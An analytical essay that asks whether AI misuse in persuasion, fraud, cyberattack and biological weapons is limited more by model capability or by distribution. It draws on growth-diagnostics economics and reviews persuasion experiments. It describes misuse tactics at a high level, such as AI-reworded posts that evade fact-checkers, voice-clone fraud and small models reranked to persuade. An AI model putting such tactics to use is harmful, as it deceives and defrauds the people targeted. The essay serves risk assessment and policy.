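# Is AI Misuse Limited by Capability or by Distribution? Evidence from Persuasion, Fraud, Cyberattack and Biological Weapons

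## What it means for distribution to be the limit on misuse

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to harm people, for example by defrauding them or breaking into their computers. Much of the concern is about large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can write, converse, program and answer technical questions. Besides the model, a person misusing it needs people or systems to target and a way for the output to take effect. Researchers disagree about which of these requirements limits harm most. Some argue that distribution is the main limit on disinformation, because getting lies in front of people is harder than writing them.

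The disagreement matters for regulation because some AI developers and laws rely on capability thresholds, which require extra safeguards once a model reaches a measured level of ability. These thresholds make most sense if harm rises as models get better. If harm depends mainly on how many people a scammer can contact, a better model may add little harm, and rules for phone companies or banks might achieve more.

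In economics, a binding constraint is the factor that currently limits an outcome, so that easing it raises the outcome and easing other factors does little. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) builds a method on this idea, prompted by countries that had carried out impressive reforms but barely grown. It gives each distortion a number, λ, for the welfare a country would gain by easing that distortion slightly, leaving aside knock-on effects. The method recommends starting with the distortion that has the largest λ, which may not be the largest distortion. For example, a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing may cause almost no loss of growth if firms have nothing worth borrowing for. Similarly, a model's weakness at a task does not limit misuse if attackers are stuck at a different step.

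### From a model to a loss

The harm chain is the ordered series of steps from obtaining a model to the harm. In a bank scam, for example, a swindler obtains a model and uses it to write a text message made to look as if it came from the recipient's bank. The swindler then needs phone numbers and accounts to send from, and the message has to get past spam filters. Most people who see it ignore it. A few reply, and somebody has to keep the conversation going until the victim agrees to pay. The payment then has to go through before a bank stops it.

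Capability, meaning what a model can do when competent people use it, matters for the text and again for the reply. Tests and trials measure it. Capability is different from uplift, which is how much using AI improves a particular person's performance compared with the tools they would otherwise have. An experienced fraudster who writes well gets little uplift from a fluent model, while someone who cannot write the victim's language gets a great deal from the same model.

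In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that test scores are only part of a computer security risk assessment, which also needs an estimate of how often attackers will adopt the capability and how much damage they would do with it. Attackers adopt a tool because it cuts their costs, lets them target more victims at once, requires less expertise or evades defences, and a high test score doesn't guarantee any of these advantages.

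Distribution covers access, reach and the deployment channel. Access is whether a would-be attacker can obtain the model, materials, equipment or entry that the harm requires. Access to an open-weight model is easy because its developer has published its parameters, so anyone can run it unsupervised. Reach is how many of the intended targets receive the message, call or attack. The deployment channel is the route by which the misuse takes effect, such as a social platform, an advertising system, a payment system or a network connection. Wide reach does not guarantee a working channel, since a scam may land in a million inboxes and earn nothing if banks block the transfers.

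Political scientists draw a similar line between receiving a message and accepting it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that most experiments on AI persuasion measure only acceptance, because they use forced exposure, in which researchers pay or require participants to take in the message. When the team bought advertisements on Meta's platforms offering people a dollar to talk to a political chatbot, 8,253 users saw the advertisement and 73 conversations (under 1%) reached a second remark from the user. The study used models from October 2024 and February 2025. A better model might have persuaded more of the people who talked, but it could not have persuaded the 8,100 or so who never began unless it had also written a better advertisement.

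These terms apply differently to the four kinds of misuse. Persuasion covers attempts to change what people believe or how they vote, and reach here means an audience. It includes influence operations, which are coordinated, deceptive campaigns whose organisers hide who they are. Fraud needs both an audience and a way to take the money. The target of a cyberattack is often a machine, so the attacker needs a way into a network and may not need to persuade anyone. For biological weapons, a model can supply information, but materials, equipment and tacit knowledge (practical skill learned by doing and hard to pass on in writing) have to come from elsewhere.

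### When the factors multiply

One simple way to put the chain together is to multiply its parts:

harm = attempts × share reached × conversion rate × loss per success

The conversion rate is the share of people reached who do what the sender wants. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a swindler sends 1,000,000 messages, 10% of them reach a reader, one reader in 1,000 pays, and each victim loses $500. The swindler reaches 100,000 readers and takes $50,000 from 100 victims. If a better model writes more convincing text and doubles the conversion rate, the swindler takes $100,000 from 200 victims. The total would also reach $100,000 if the swindler instead sent 2,000,000 messages, got 20% of the original messages to a reader, or took $1,000 from each victim. Doubling any factor doubles the harm, so on this arithmetic no single factor is the bottleneck.

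A factor becomes a bottleneck when it hits a ceiling or costs far more to raise than the others. If doubling the conversion rate costs $20 in model fees, and doubling the number of delivered messages costs $30,000 in new accounts and contact lists, a scammer will buy the better text immediately. Delivery then limits the scam until a new model makes it cheap to raise conversion again. Delivery may also have a lower ceiling. If 10% of messages already arrive, that share can rise at most tenfold, while a conversion rate of one in 1,000 could in theory rise a thousandfold. Experiments would have to show how much of that increase better text could achieve.

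The factors can also interfere with one another. If a scammer sends twice as many messages, the phone company may tighten its filters, so that a smaller share of them reaches people. Doubling the attempts may then bring in much less than double the money. Hausmann and colleagues include a second term in their equation for such interactions, because easing one distortion in an economy can worsen another and, in bad cases, leave the country worse off.

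*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models production in which a mistake in any of several tasks damages the whole product. If a job has ten steps that must all go right, and a worker gets each one right 90% of the time, the job succeeds about 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. A fairly small gain in skill at every step can therefore turn an unreliable attacker into a reliable one, which is a reason to take capability seriously in harms that need many steps in a row.

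### When the smallest input decides

In the weakest-link model, the smallest input determines the amount of harm, and improving any other input has no effect. In this example, which again uses invented numbers, each stage of the scam has a daily capacity, measured in victims.

| Situation | Text | Delivery | Replies | Payment | Victims per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
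| Ten times as much text | 10,000 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| More payment accounts | 10,000 | 50 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| A model answers the replies | 10,000 | 50 | 500 | 60 | 50 |

Generating ten times as much text doesn't help the swindler, who can only collect from ten people a day. More payment accounts raise the number of victims to 40 a day, at which point the staff who answer replies have no hours left. A model that can hold the conversation removes that limit, and the number rises to 50, where delivery becomes the limit. Anyone who assessed this scam at the start would have concluded that better AI made no difference, but it did once the swindler had more payment accounts.

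Binding constraints move like this in real economies. The Dominican Republic grew very fast for more than a decade after modest reforms, then fell into a banking crisis in 2002. Hausmann and colleagues read the crash as a sign that weak institutions, which the country could tolerate at first, did more harm as it grew. *Is Electricity Supply a Binding Constraint to Economic Growth in Developing Countries?* (McCulloch and Zileviciute, 2017) reviews studies that used their method and describes its central idea similarly, saying that only one or a few constraints bind at any moment, and that once a country has eased those it moves on to the next.

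Most real harms probably lie somewhere between multiplication and the strict weakest link. Economists have a formula for the ground between, which Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use to study automation:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the output of task i, and σ (sigma) measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set σ below 1, so total output cannot exceed that of the scarcest task, even if every other task is unlimited. With σ at 0.5 and two tasks at 10 and 100, output is about 9.1. Doubling the plentiful task raises output only to 9.5, while doubling the scarce one raises it to 16.7. As σ falls towards zero, the formula approaches the strict weakest link, and as σ rises towards 1 (with weights on the tasks that sum to one), it approaches a form of multiplication. Jones and Tonetti are concerned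 with economic growth and do not estimate σ for crime. Their formula still makes the disagreement about misuse more exact, because much of that disagreement is about how far a better model can make up for a shortage of something else.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) argues that when the steps of a job depend on one another, the share of them that AI can do may be a misleading guide to how AI will affect the occupation. By the same reasoning, a model that can perform eight of the ten steps in an attack has not brought the attacker 80% of the way to causing harm.

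Weak links in an attacker's chain can limit misuse, but the systems the attacker wants to damage have weak links too, and a defender has to protect all of them. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI and may speed up its risks, since breaking one link can do severe damage.

### How to tell which constraint binds

Rodrik (2010), in *Diagnostics before Prescription*, recommends asking what we would see in an economy if the suspected constraint were the binding one. He concedes that the evidence will rarely settle the matter but says it can often narrow a long list of possible constraints to a short one. Santos and Hani, in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, add that we can judge an input only relative to the inputs it works with. Three tests of this kind also apply to misuse.

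The most direct test is to change one factor and hold the rest fixed. Experimenters do this when they give a model to some participants and only ordinary tools to others. Sometimes outside events change the factor instead. El Salvador received a large increase in remittances, money that emigrants send home, and if a lack of savings had been holding back investment, investment should have risen. It didn't rise, and domestic saving fell by almost as much as remittances grew. Hausmann and colleagues concluded that the country lacked profitable things to invest in. The weakness of this test for AI is that the experimenter chooses the level of every other factor. If participants are forced to see the material, for example, the share of people reached is fixed at or near 100%. If the factors multiply, the measured effect can still be scaled down to a realistic audience. But if the outcome depends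 only on the weakest factor, the effect may disappear outside the laboratory.

Prices can also help identify a binding constraint, which is usually in short supply and therefore expensive. The Growth Lab at Harvard makes this point in describing its fieldwork, and Jones argues in lecture slides on AI that bottlenecks earn high returns because they are the source of scarcity. For example, Brazil and El Salvador both saved little, but in a 2001 comparison of 16 Latin American countries, Brazil had the highest real lending rates and El Salvador the lowest, which suggests that only Brazil was short of savings. Criminals also buy and sell their inputs, so comparing what they pay for good text and for working accounts could help show which is scarcer.

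However, a high price is not necessarily a sign of a binding constraint. McCulloch and Zileviciute found this for electricity when they reviewed 55 country studies, over 40% of which identified it as a binding constraint. They also note that economic growth raises demand for power and so may itself cause a shortage. A stolen account could likewise be expensive because the trade is growing quickly, or because the seller charges more to cover the risk of arrest.

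The remaining test is to see what happens when an input disappears. Lukošiūtė and Swanda give an example from phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords or money. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that counts such attacks, recorded only a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop. It attributed the drop to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away internet domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited phishing. They caution that criminals may have been slow to adopt the new tools, and their paper's figures stop in 2024.

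The Freenom case is good evidence that free domain names mattered, but weaker evidence that text did not. If the factors multiply, removing any of them reduces harm, so phishing could have fallen because attackers lost the domains, even while better text was pushing it up. Removing all of an essential input stops the harm whether or not that input was scarce. A partial cut is more informative because, under the weakest-link model, a small loss of a plentiful input changes nothing, while a small loss of the scarce input reduces harm at once. The drop also has to last, since attackers who find a substitute within a month were short of that input only for that month.

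## The argument for a distribution bottleneck, and replies to it

In January 2023, researchers at OpenAI, Georgetown University and the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), which forecast how language models would change the actors who run influence operations, their behaviour and their content. The researchers expected cheaper writing to attract more actors, including firms that sell propaganda to clients. Campaigns would grow, and propagandists could try new tactics, such as chatbots that argue with one person at a time. Propagandists who did not know the target country well would produce better text. The text would also be harder to trace, because investigators often expose an operation by finding identical text on many accounts, and a model can word every post differently.

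The forecast included a rough test of when a model saves money. A propagandist who uses one still pays somebody to read its output and throw away the bad posts. Leaving aside the small cost of running the model, it pays for itself when

L_r / L_h > 1 / p

where L_r is the number of posts a person can review in an hour, L_h is the number that person could write, and p is the share of the model's posts that are usable. Someone who can review five posts in the time it takes to write one saves money if more than a fifth of the output is usable.

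*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimates how much language models could save on producing content for influence operations. Press reports about Russian operations suggested that workers earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and wrote 5 to 25 posts an hour, or about 44 cents a post on average. Generating a post with a model cost less than 2.5 cents. With a human reviewer's wages included, a highly reliable model cut the cost of content by up to 70%.

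Goldstein and colleagues listed four things a propagandist needs: a model that writes realistic text, access to that model, infrastructure for distributing the text, and a susceptible audience. They recommended working on all four because they thought no single measure would be enough. An earlier Georgetown study, CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), tested OpenAI's GPT-3 model on six propaganda tasks. It advised defenders to focus on fake accounts and other infrastructure, because GPT-3's writing was too hard to distinguish from human writing for anyone to police authorship.

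### Kapoor and Narayanan's argument

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, went further and argued that AI changes little about disinformation. Their summary on the blog AI as Normal Technology, *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* (2023), states the claim most bluntly: "the bottleneck has always been distributing disinformation, not generating it". They had sketched the idea in early 2023, after someone leaked Meta's LLaMA model, in *The LLaMA Is Out of the Bag*, where they credited it to the philosopher Seth Lazar. They set it out in full that June in *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*. The Knight First Amendment Institute published both pieces.

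Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. Disinformation has no effect until people see it.
2. Making it was already cheap, since anyone good with Photoshop could produce a convincing fake.
3. Getting it into people's feeds costs far more than making it.
4. Generative AI lowers the cost of making it and does nothing to the cost of getting it into feeds.
5. Therefore generative AI will not make disinformation radically more effective.

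Their main example is a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, which briefly moved the stock market in 2023. The picture was AI-generated and badly made, with fence bars that blurred into each other. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the hoax's success to the blue check on the hoaxer's Twitter account, which made it look like a news organisation, and to verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers that repeated the claim. An old photograph of a bombing might have worked as well. The case is good evidence that image quality did not limit the hoax. It fits less well with the premise that distribution is expensive, since a cheap verified account helped the hoaxer reach a large audience.

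They would therefore rather strengthen fact-checking and have platforms share digital fingerprints of known fakes, so that a hoaxer who loses a post on one platform cannot repost it on another. They think it is a mistake to focus on identifying AI content, as watermarks (hidden marks in a model's output), provenance standards (records of where an image came from) and detection software do. They also think these measures fail to identify it reliably. A bad actor can ignore a voluntary provenance standard or strip the watermark out of an open model, and OpenAI's own detector missed about three-quarters of AI-written text.

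These are separate objections, and only the one about the wrong target depends on distribution being the bottleneck. That objection is itself open to doubt, because even if distribution is the bottleneck, reliably detecting machine-written text could help a platform find networks of fake accounts. Goldstein and colleagues' list of measures against distribution includes cooperation between platforms and AI companies to identify such text.

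Kapoor and Narayanan give no prices to support the premise that distribution costs far more than content, and Musser says only that content may be the cheaper part for some operations. How much a campaign gains from cheaper content depends on the size of that gap. If a campaign spends 10% of its budget on content, a 70% cut in that cost saves 7% of the budget, which would pay for about 8% more of the same campaign. Musser cites a report that the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation behind the 2016 campaign against the US election, had a budget of about $10 million in 2014 and set half of it aside for cash payments, probably salaries. If all those salaries had paid for writing, the same cut would have let the agency grow by about half. The true figure is lower because staff also spent time running accounts, but nobody has published the split. Content was still an expense, since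 the agency had 400 people producing material for 470 pages, accounts and groups, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2025).

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, made a similar point that October in Schneier on Security's *Political Disinformation and AI* (2023). "The hard part is distribution," Schneier wrote, because a propagandist needs fake accounts to post from and more fake accounts to spread the posts to a wider public. Companies such as Meta had become much better at removing these accounts, and Meta had just taken down 7,704 Facebook accounts and 954 pages belonging to one Chinese campaign. But Schneier expected AI to affect distribution too, because developers were already connecting models to tools that would make it easier to spread content. If they succeed, one of Kapoor and Narayanan's premises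 no longer holds.

### Demand, attention and trust

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, agree that reaching people costs more than writing for them. They also argue that extra content would go unread, because more supply raises consumption only if people want more misinformation than they can find. Misinformation is already free and plentiful, yet the average internet user sees very little of it, and a small group who look for it account for most of the consumption. Better fakes would not easily shift the balance from reliable news to misinformation either, because reliable news is so much more common that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable news.

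Two of the three, Simon and Altay (2025), returned to the subject after the 2024 elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)*. They describe attention as "the main bottleneck" because campaigns already swamp voters with messages, and each new one has to compete with all the others and with entertainment. Trust is a further obstacle, because most people get their news from a few sources they know, and AI can hardly make the sender of a video more trustworthy, even if it improves the video. In *Generative AI and elections*, an excerpt from the paper, they expect a poor phone video shared by the BBC to have far more impact than a high-quality one shared by an ordinary social media user.

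Sceptics often invoke demand and distribution together, but they are different constraints. A million free deliveries would let a propagandist do much more harm if distribution is scarce, but if demand is scarce, most would go to people who ignore the message or already agree with it. Simon and Altay cite a trial in which 1.7 million persuadable American voters received an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with only small effects on who turned out to vote. The limit there was persuasion rather than reach, and a more persuasive model could in principle do better, so the trial is poor support for the view that capability does not matter.

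Kapoor and Narayanan also put more weight on demand in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2024). They found that people could have made the deceptive fakes cheaply without AI. They think the demand argument fits best where evenly matched parties have already given polarised voters all the misinformation they want. Simon, Altay and Mercier likewise warn that their evidence comes mostly from rich democracies with competitive media.

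### Replies to the argument

One reply is that cheaper content lets in new actors. In *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (Axios, 2025), an investigator at Alethea, a company that detects disinformation, said generative AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to sell influence services. Schneier expected more governments to join in too, noting that each US national election since 2016 had drawn in another country, first Russia, then China, then Iran. But all three were involved before ChatGPT was released, so language models cannot explain that trend.

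Newcomers also have to find an audience. The reply works best for those who already have one but are short of writers, such as a marketing firm that runs popular pages. It shows that the number of attempts can rise even if no single campaign reaches more people. Total harm may not rise, though, because the campaigns compete for the same attention.

Another reply is that producing more text can matter even when reach stays the same. Some channels have no gatekeeper and come with an audience. Goldstein and colleagues describe a medical student who submitted comments written by GPT-2, a weak early model, when Idaho asked the public about changes to its health programme for people on low incomes. Volunteers could not tell these from comments written by people. Officials read every comment, so writing them was most of the work. Professional propagandists also produce more with AI. *Generative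 propaganda: Evidence of AI's impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign* (2025) found that a site with ties to Russia published more articles, on a wider range of subjects, after it adopted AI, and that they stayed as persuasive as before. Simon and Altay would expect most of this extra material to go unread.

Varied wording can also help posts avoid detection. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a separate study despite the similar title, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections. An Indian influencer told them that captions from ChatGPT helped a paid hashtag campaign evade fact-checkers, who catch repeated wording. Operators in India still paid people to post, which suggests that distribution remained a real expense. But if fewer posts and accounts are lost to detection, AI has lowered the cost of distribution. Rewording may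 also change how readers respond. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (2025), which Daepp and colleagues cite, reports an experiment in which people were more likely to take reworded posts for a genuine consensus than identical ones.

Personalisation could also win more converts from the same audience, and Kapoor and Narayanan partly concede this. In their essay on LLaMA, they say that the ability to hold a personalised conversation is probably the biggest threat from language models in both disinformation and fraud. Simon and Altay answer that the evidence is thin. In experiments by Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts, messages that GPT-4 tailored to the reader had no statistically significant advantage in persuasion over untailored ones. Simon and Altay add that good tailoring needs detailed, current data about each person. Those experiments tested written messages,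 though, and in a conversation the model can ask people about themselves. The personalisation argument shows that harm can grow even if reach is fixed, but not by how much.

Daepp and colleagues explicitly disagree with Kapoor, Narayanan and Simon. They studied why so few deceptive deepfakes of candidates appeared, and found that social pressure explained more than quality, cost and distribution did. Indian creators feared prosecution and the loss of their reputations. Balram Vishwakarma, who runs a social media marketing firm, told the researchers that the industry was small and that nobody would hire him again if he did something shady. Others made their use of AI obvious because a cartoonish image could convey the message with less legal risk. Social context also made the fakes that did appear less effective. A Taiwanese fact-checker dismissed a video of a US politician backing a Taiwanese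 party because newspapers around the world would have reported it if it were real.

Well-funded campaigns bought distribution by hiring influencers, paying content farms (businesses that build online audiences and sell access to them), or messaging voters directly on encrypted apps.

Daepp and colleagues provide useful evidence about why people chose not to make a certain kind of fake, but Kapoor and Narayanan are concerned with how much effect disinformation has once somebody makes it. Both could be right. A market in distribution also does not show that distribution is plentiful. Campaigns pay for it because they cannot get enough of it free, and the interviews do not include prices, so we cannot tell whether it was a small expense or the largest one.

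The social explanation is also strongest for people with a reputation to protect. Daepp and colleagues say that it does little to restrain foreign states or anonymous troll groups, and they interviewed creators only in India. They do establish that willingness can limit misuse separately from capability and distribution. Indian fact-checkers saw fewer voice clones made with ElevenLabs, a commercial voice generator, after the company began charging a dollar a month, a trivial fee that nonetheless tied users to an identifiable account.

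### How far the argument carries beyond propaganda

Kapoor and Narayanan extended their argument to spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to one person. Email filters check the sender and the attachment as well as the wording, and browsers and operating systems add protection if the victim clicks. But they exempted voice-cloning scams and fake intimate images, partly because these do harm without scale or wide distribution. By that standard, the argument cannot be assumed to apply to a break-in to a hospital's network or the release of a pathogen, where one success may be enough.

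In fraud, the bottleneck in distribution may be collecting payment rather than delivering messages. Mass spammers may not even want better writing. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a well-known paper which argues that spammers make their messages unconvincing on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply and the spammers waste no time on sceptics. That reasoning would be weaker if a model handled the replies, because sceptics would take up almost none of the spammer's time.

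Voice cloning is different because it gave scammers a new ability. In one case, an employee transferred 220,000 euros after a call that seemed to come from the boss. Capability mattered in that case, but so did having a bank account that could receive the money. The social pressures that Daepp and colleagues found offer little protection against scammers because they are already breaking the law.

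The argument fits cyberattack less well, because technical skill can itself provide access to targets. Writing well does not give a propagandist followers, but an intruder who can find an unknown flaw in an internet-facing server can get in without buying a password or fooling an employee. A model capable of finding such flaws therefore provides access too. Other parts of an attack, such as turning stolen data into money, may still depend on things that technical skill cannot supply. Some researchers also expect AI to win its own audience in persuasion, which would undermine the argument in the area it fits best.

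Biological weapons need no audience, so the limits that demand and attention place on propaganda do not apply to them. Published information is roughly comparable to easily produced content in propaganda, since a model that supplies more may add little if plenty is already available. A better model also does little to help an attacker who lacks materials. The comparison with propaganda is less certain for an attacker who lacks tacit knowledge, because a model that coaches a beginner through mistakes might replace some of the practice.

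In early 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that people should rethink the risk if there were still no reports of malicious use a few months after the LLaMA leak. But a lack of reports is weak evidence because people try to hide misuse, and it cannot show which input was missing. Cases in which only the model changes, or only another input, would be more informative.

| Domain | Evidence that the model is not the main limit | Evidence that it is |
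|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Operations that adopt better models gain no readers or converts, while gaining or losing accounts changes their audience at once | With the same accounts and budget, operations reach or persuade more people after adopting a better model |
| Fraud | Losses follow the supply of contacts and payment accounts, whichever model scammers use | With contacts and payment routes unchanged, losses rise when scammers adopt a better model |
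| Cyberattack | Attackers with better models still rely on stolen or purchased access, and break into no more systems | Attackers who start with no access break into more systems as models improve |
| Biology | Beginners with a model do no better in the laboratory than beginners with ordinary tools, or do better but cannot obtain materials | Beginners with a model complete work that others cannot, and could obtain the materials |

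## Persuasion experiments, in which researchers supply the audience

In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller described persuasion as a process with two steps, receiving a message and then accepting or rejecting it. Chen and colleagues built their study of chatbots on this model. In its simplest form, the number of people a campaign persuades is:

people persuaded = people targeted × share who receive the message × share of those who change their minds

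Forced exposure fixes the second factor at close to 100%, so an experiment measures only the third. It leaves out the work of finding people who will listen, and real campaigns spend heavily on that. Researchers can still scale the result down to a realistic audience if people who choose to talk to a chatbot respond much as paid participants do.

### How far a conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, which argued for a position the researchers had chosen. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could collect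 their fee after two exchanges, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and took nine minutes.

The best models of early 2025 raised agreement by an average of about 10.6 points. A small shift by everybody can produce the same average as a large shift by a few, so the figure does not mean that one person in ten changed sides.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved readers 6.1 points, and that a conversation with the same model moved people 2.9 points more. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), however, found that interactive and personally tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The advantage of conversation is probably real, since the British experiments found it for two different models, but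 its size may depend on how researchers set up the exchange.

More capable models persuaded more, but the gains were modest. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 points, or 15% of what the best models already achieved. Later training made more difference. Two versions of GPT-4o that were the same size but were trained differently after the initial stage were 3.5 points apart. The team also raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, matching the weaker GPT-4o version, by having a second model choose its most persuasive replies. A propagandist therefore may not need the largest models, and a developer's refusal to help would not stop someone who ran a small one.

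The earlier experiments by Hackenburg and Margetts tested personalisation in written messages. In the 2025 conversations, giving the model information about the participant added 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5. Models without that information could still respond to whatever people told them, so the experiment measured the value of data collected beforehand. Telling models to argue with facts and evidence raised the effect more, from 8.3 points to 10.6, but it also made some models less accurate. For the later version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under others.

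A second large study, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, tested whether chatbots could change people's preferences between candidates in three elections, including the 2024 US presidential race. More than 2,000 Americans talked for about six minutes with a model that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris. Pro-Trump models moved Harris voters toward Trump, and Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes similar movement toward the less preferred candidate in all three countries. The American effect is well below the roughly 10-point effect on policy issues, perhaps because voters already knew what they thought of Trump and Harris. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them,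 and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects may not carry over to a real campaign.

### Chatbots against advertisements and professionals

A persuasive chatbot is a new danger only if it works better than the methods campaigns already use. Chen and colleagues compared the two in a pair of experiments with 10,417 people recruited through Prolific. The first, in December 2024, had 5,150 participants. Some watched a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that states charge their residents. Others discussed the question with the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

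The chatbot raised the share of people supporting the policy by 15.5 percentage points, and the video raised it by 15.7. After five weeks the effects had fallen to 6.9 and 7.0 points. The chatbot was equally persuasive whether it posed as a human or said it was an AI. These figures measure shares of people, so they are closer to votes than the average ratings in the British experiments are.

The second experiment, in March 2025, had 5,267 participants and used a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers replaced the long video with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds and tested three issues. The chatbot did better at arguing against a higher minimum wage (12.5 points to 9.7), and the advertisement did better on letting transgender people use the restroom that matches the gender they live as (9.8 to 6.0). On immigration they were about level, at 20.3 for the chatbot and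 19.1 for the advertisement. Across the three issues, chatbots and advertisements won over almost the same share of people.

A year later, newer models were more persuasive than campaign advertisements. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. In their first experiment, in August 2025, four models raised support for the immigration policy by an average of 20.3 points, against 13.5 for a campaign advertisement. On the minimum wage, the models averaged 13.6 points, also more than the advertisement. A technical fault had turned that issue's advertisement into a blank page, so the researchers used its 9.7-point effect from the 2025 study, which fell to 5.9 points when they adjusted for differences between the samples.

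Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. Their results are weaker evidence for this than for the ranking. On immigration, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 20.3 points in March 2025, the same as the average of the four models in August, while the advertisement's effect fell from 19.1 to 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots improved by about one point, within the margin of error. Most of the chatbots' new lead came from weaker results for the advertisements.

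Their second experiment, in November 2025, found that models differ in how persuasive they are, though it included no advertisement for comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7% of people to the other side of an issue, GPT-5 15.6%, Gemini 3 14.7% and Grok 4 11.8%. The instruction to argue with facts, which had worked well in the British experiments, made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0.

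Better evidence of progress comes from contests between AI and people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) matched AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. In one test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI by 21.3 pence.

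AI seems to have won largely through volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. Long replies may limit reach, because people have to be willing to read them. Someone paid for a 14-minute conversation may read them all, but someone who clicked on an advertisement may give up after the first. Writing more could therefore make a chatbot more persuasive in the laboratory but lose it part of its audience elsewhere.

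All these studies measured actual changes in attitude, but companies have sometimes used a weaker method. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI for rating its o1 model mainly on how persuasive people thought its messages were. Such judgements rarely match the messages' effect on people's opinions. OpenAI has since removed persuasion from the risks it tracks.

### Finding people to talk to

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues call voluntary engagement outside a survey a "critical bottleneck" for AI persuasion. Chen and colleagues tried to measure this engagement by recruiting people in three ways.

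The researchers first spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements that invited people to talk to a chatbot without offering payment. The advertisements reached 14,523 accounts and drew 650 clicks, but only 55 people typed anything to the chatbot. The second campaign offered a $1 gift card and reached 8,253 viewers. Of these, 102 sent at least one message and 73 sent two or more. Many others came for the gift card, and users typed nothing in 59% of the conversations that opened. The third method was to return to Prolific, where a conversation costs about $2.39 but the pool of American users is only around 110,000.

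The researchers then asked what the paid advertisement would achieve if it reached 130 million people, about half of American adults. The arithmetic is short:

73 / 8,253 = 0.88% of viewers hold a conversation

130,000,000 × 0.88% ≈ 1.1 million conversations

1.1 million × 5% ≈ 57,000 votes

The 5% is the paper's rounded estimate of the effect that remains about a month after a conversation. Its tables put the effect nearer 7%, which would give about 80,000 votes. But counting these as votes is generous, because the participants changed their opinion on college fees and nobody measured how they voted. The table below keeps the 5% and changes one factor at a time.

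| Case | Conversations | Lasting effect | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the test | 1.1 million | 5 points | 57,000 |
| Model twice as persuasive | 1.1 million | 10 points | 115,000 |
| Twice as many people talk | 2.3 million | 5 points | 115,000 |
| One viewer in ten talks | 13 million | 5 points | 650,000 |

Doubling persuasiveness has the same effect as doubling uptake because the two are multiplied, but uptake has more room to rise. It could in theory increase 113-fold before everyone was having a conversation. Persuasiveness could increase only twentyfold, at which point every conversation would change a mind permanently, and that would yield only 1.1 million votes.

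The two factors also differ in how easily a campaign can change them. Offering viewers a dollar tripled the share who typed anything, from 0.4% to 1.2%, and lowered the cost of each conversation. The comparison is rough because the two campaigns ran a month apart and counted viewers slightly differently. Still, the increase is much larger than the 15% gain that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues expect from a model trained with ten times the computing power. None of these tests came close to 10% uptake on social media, and it is unclear what would.

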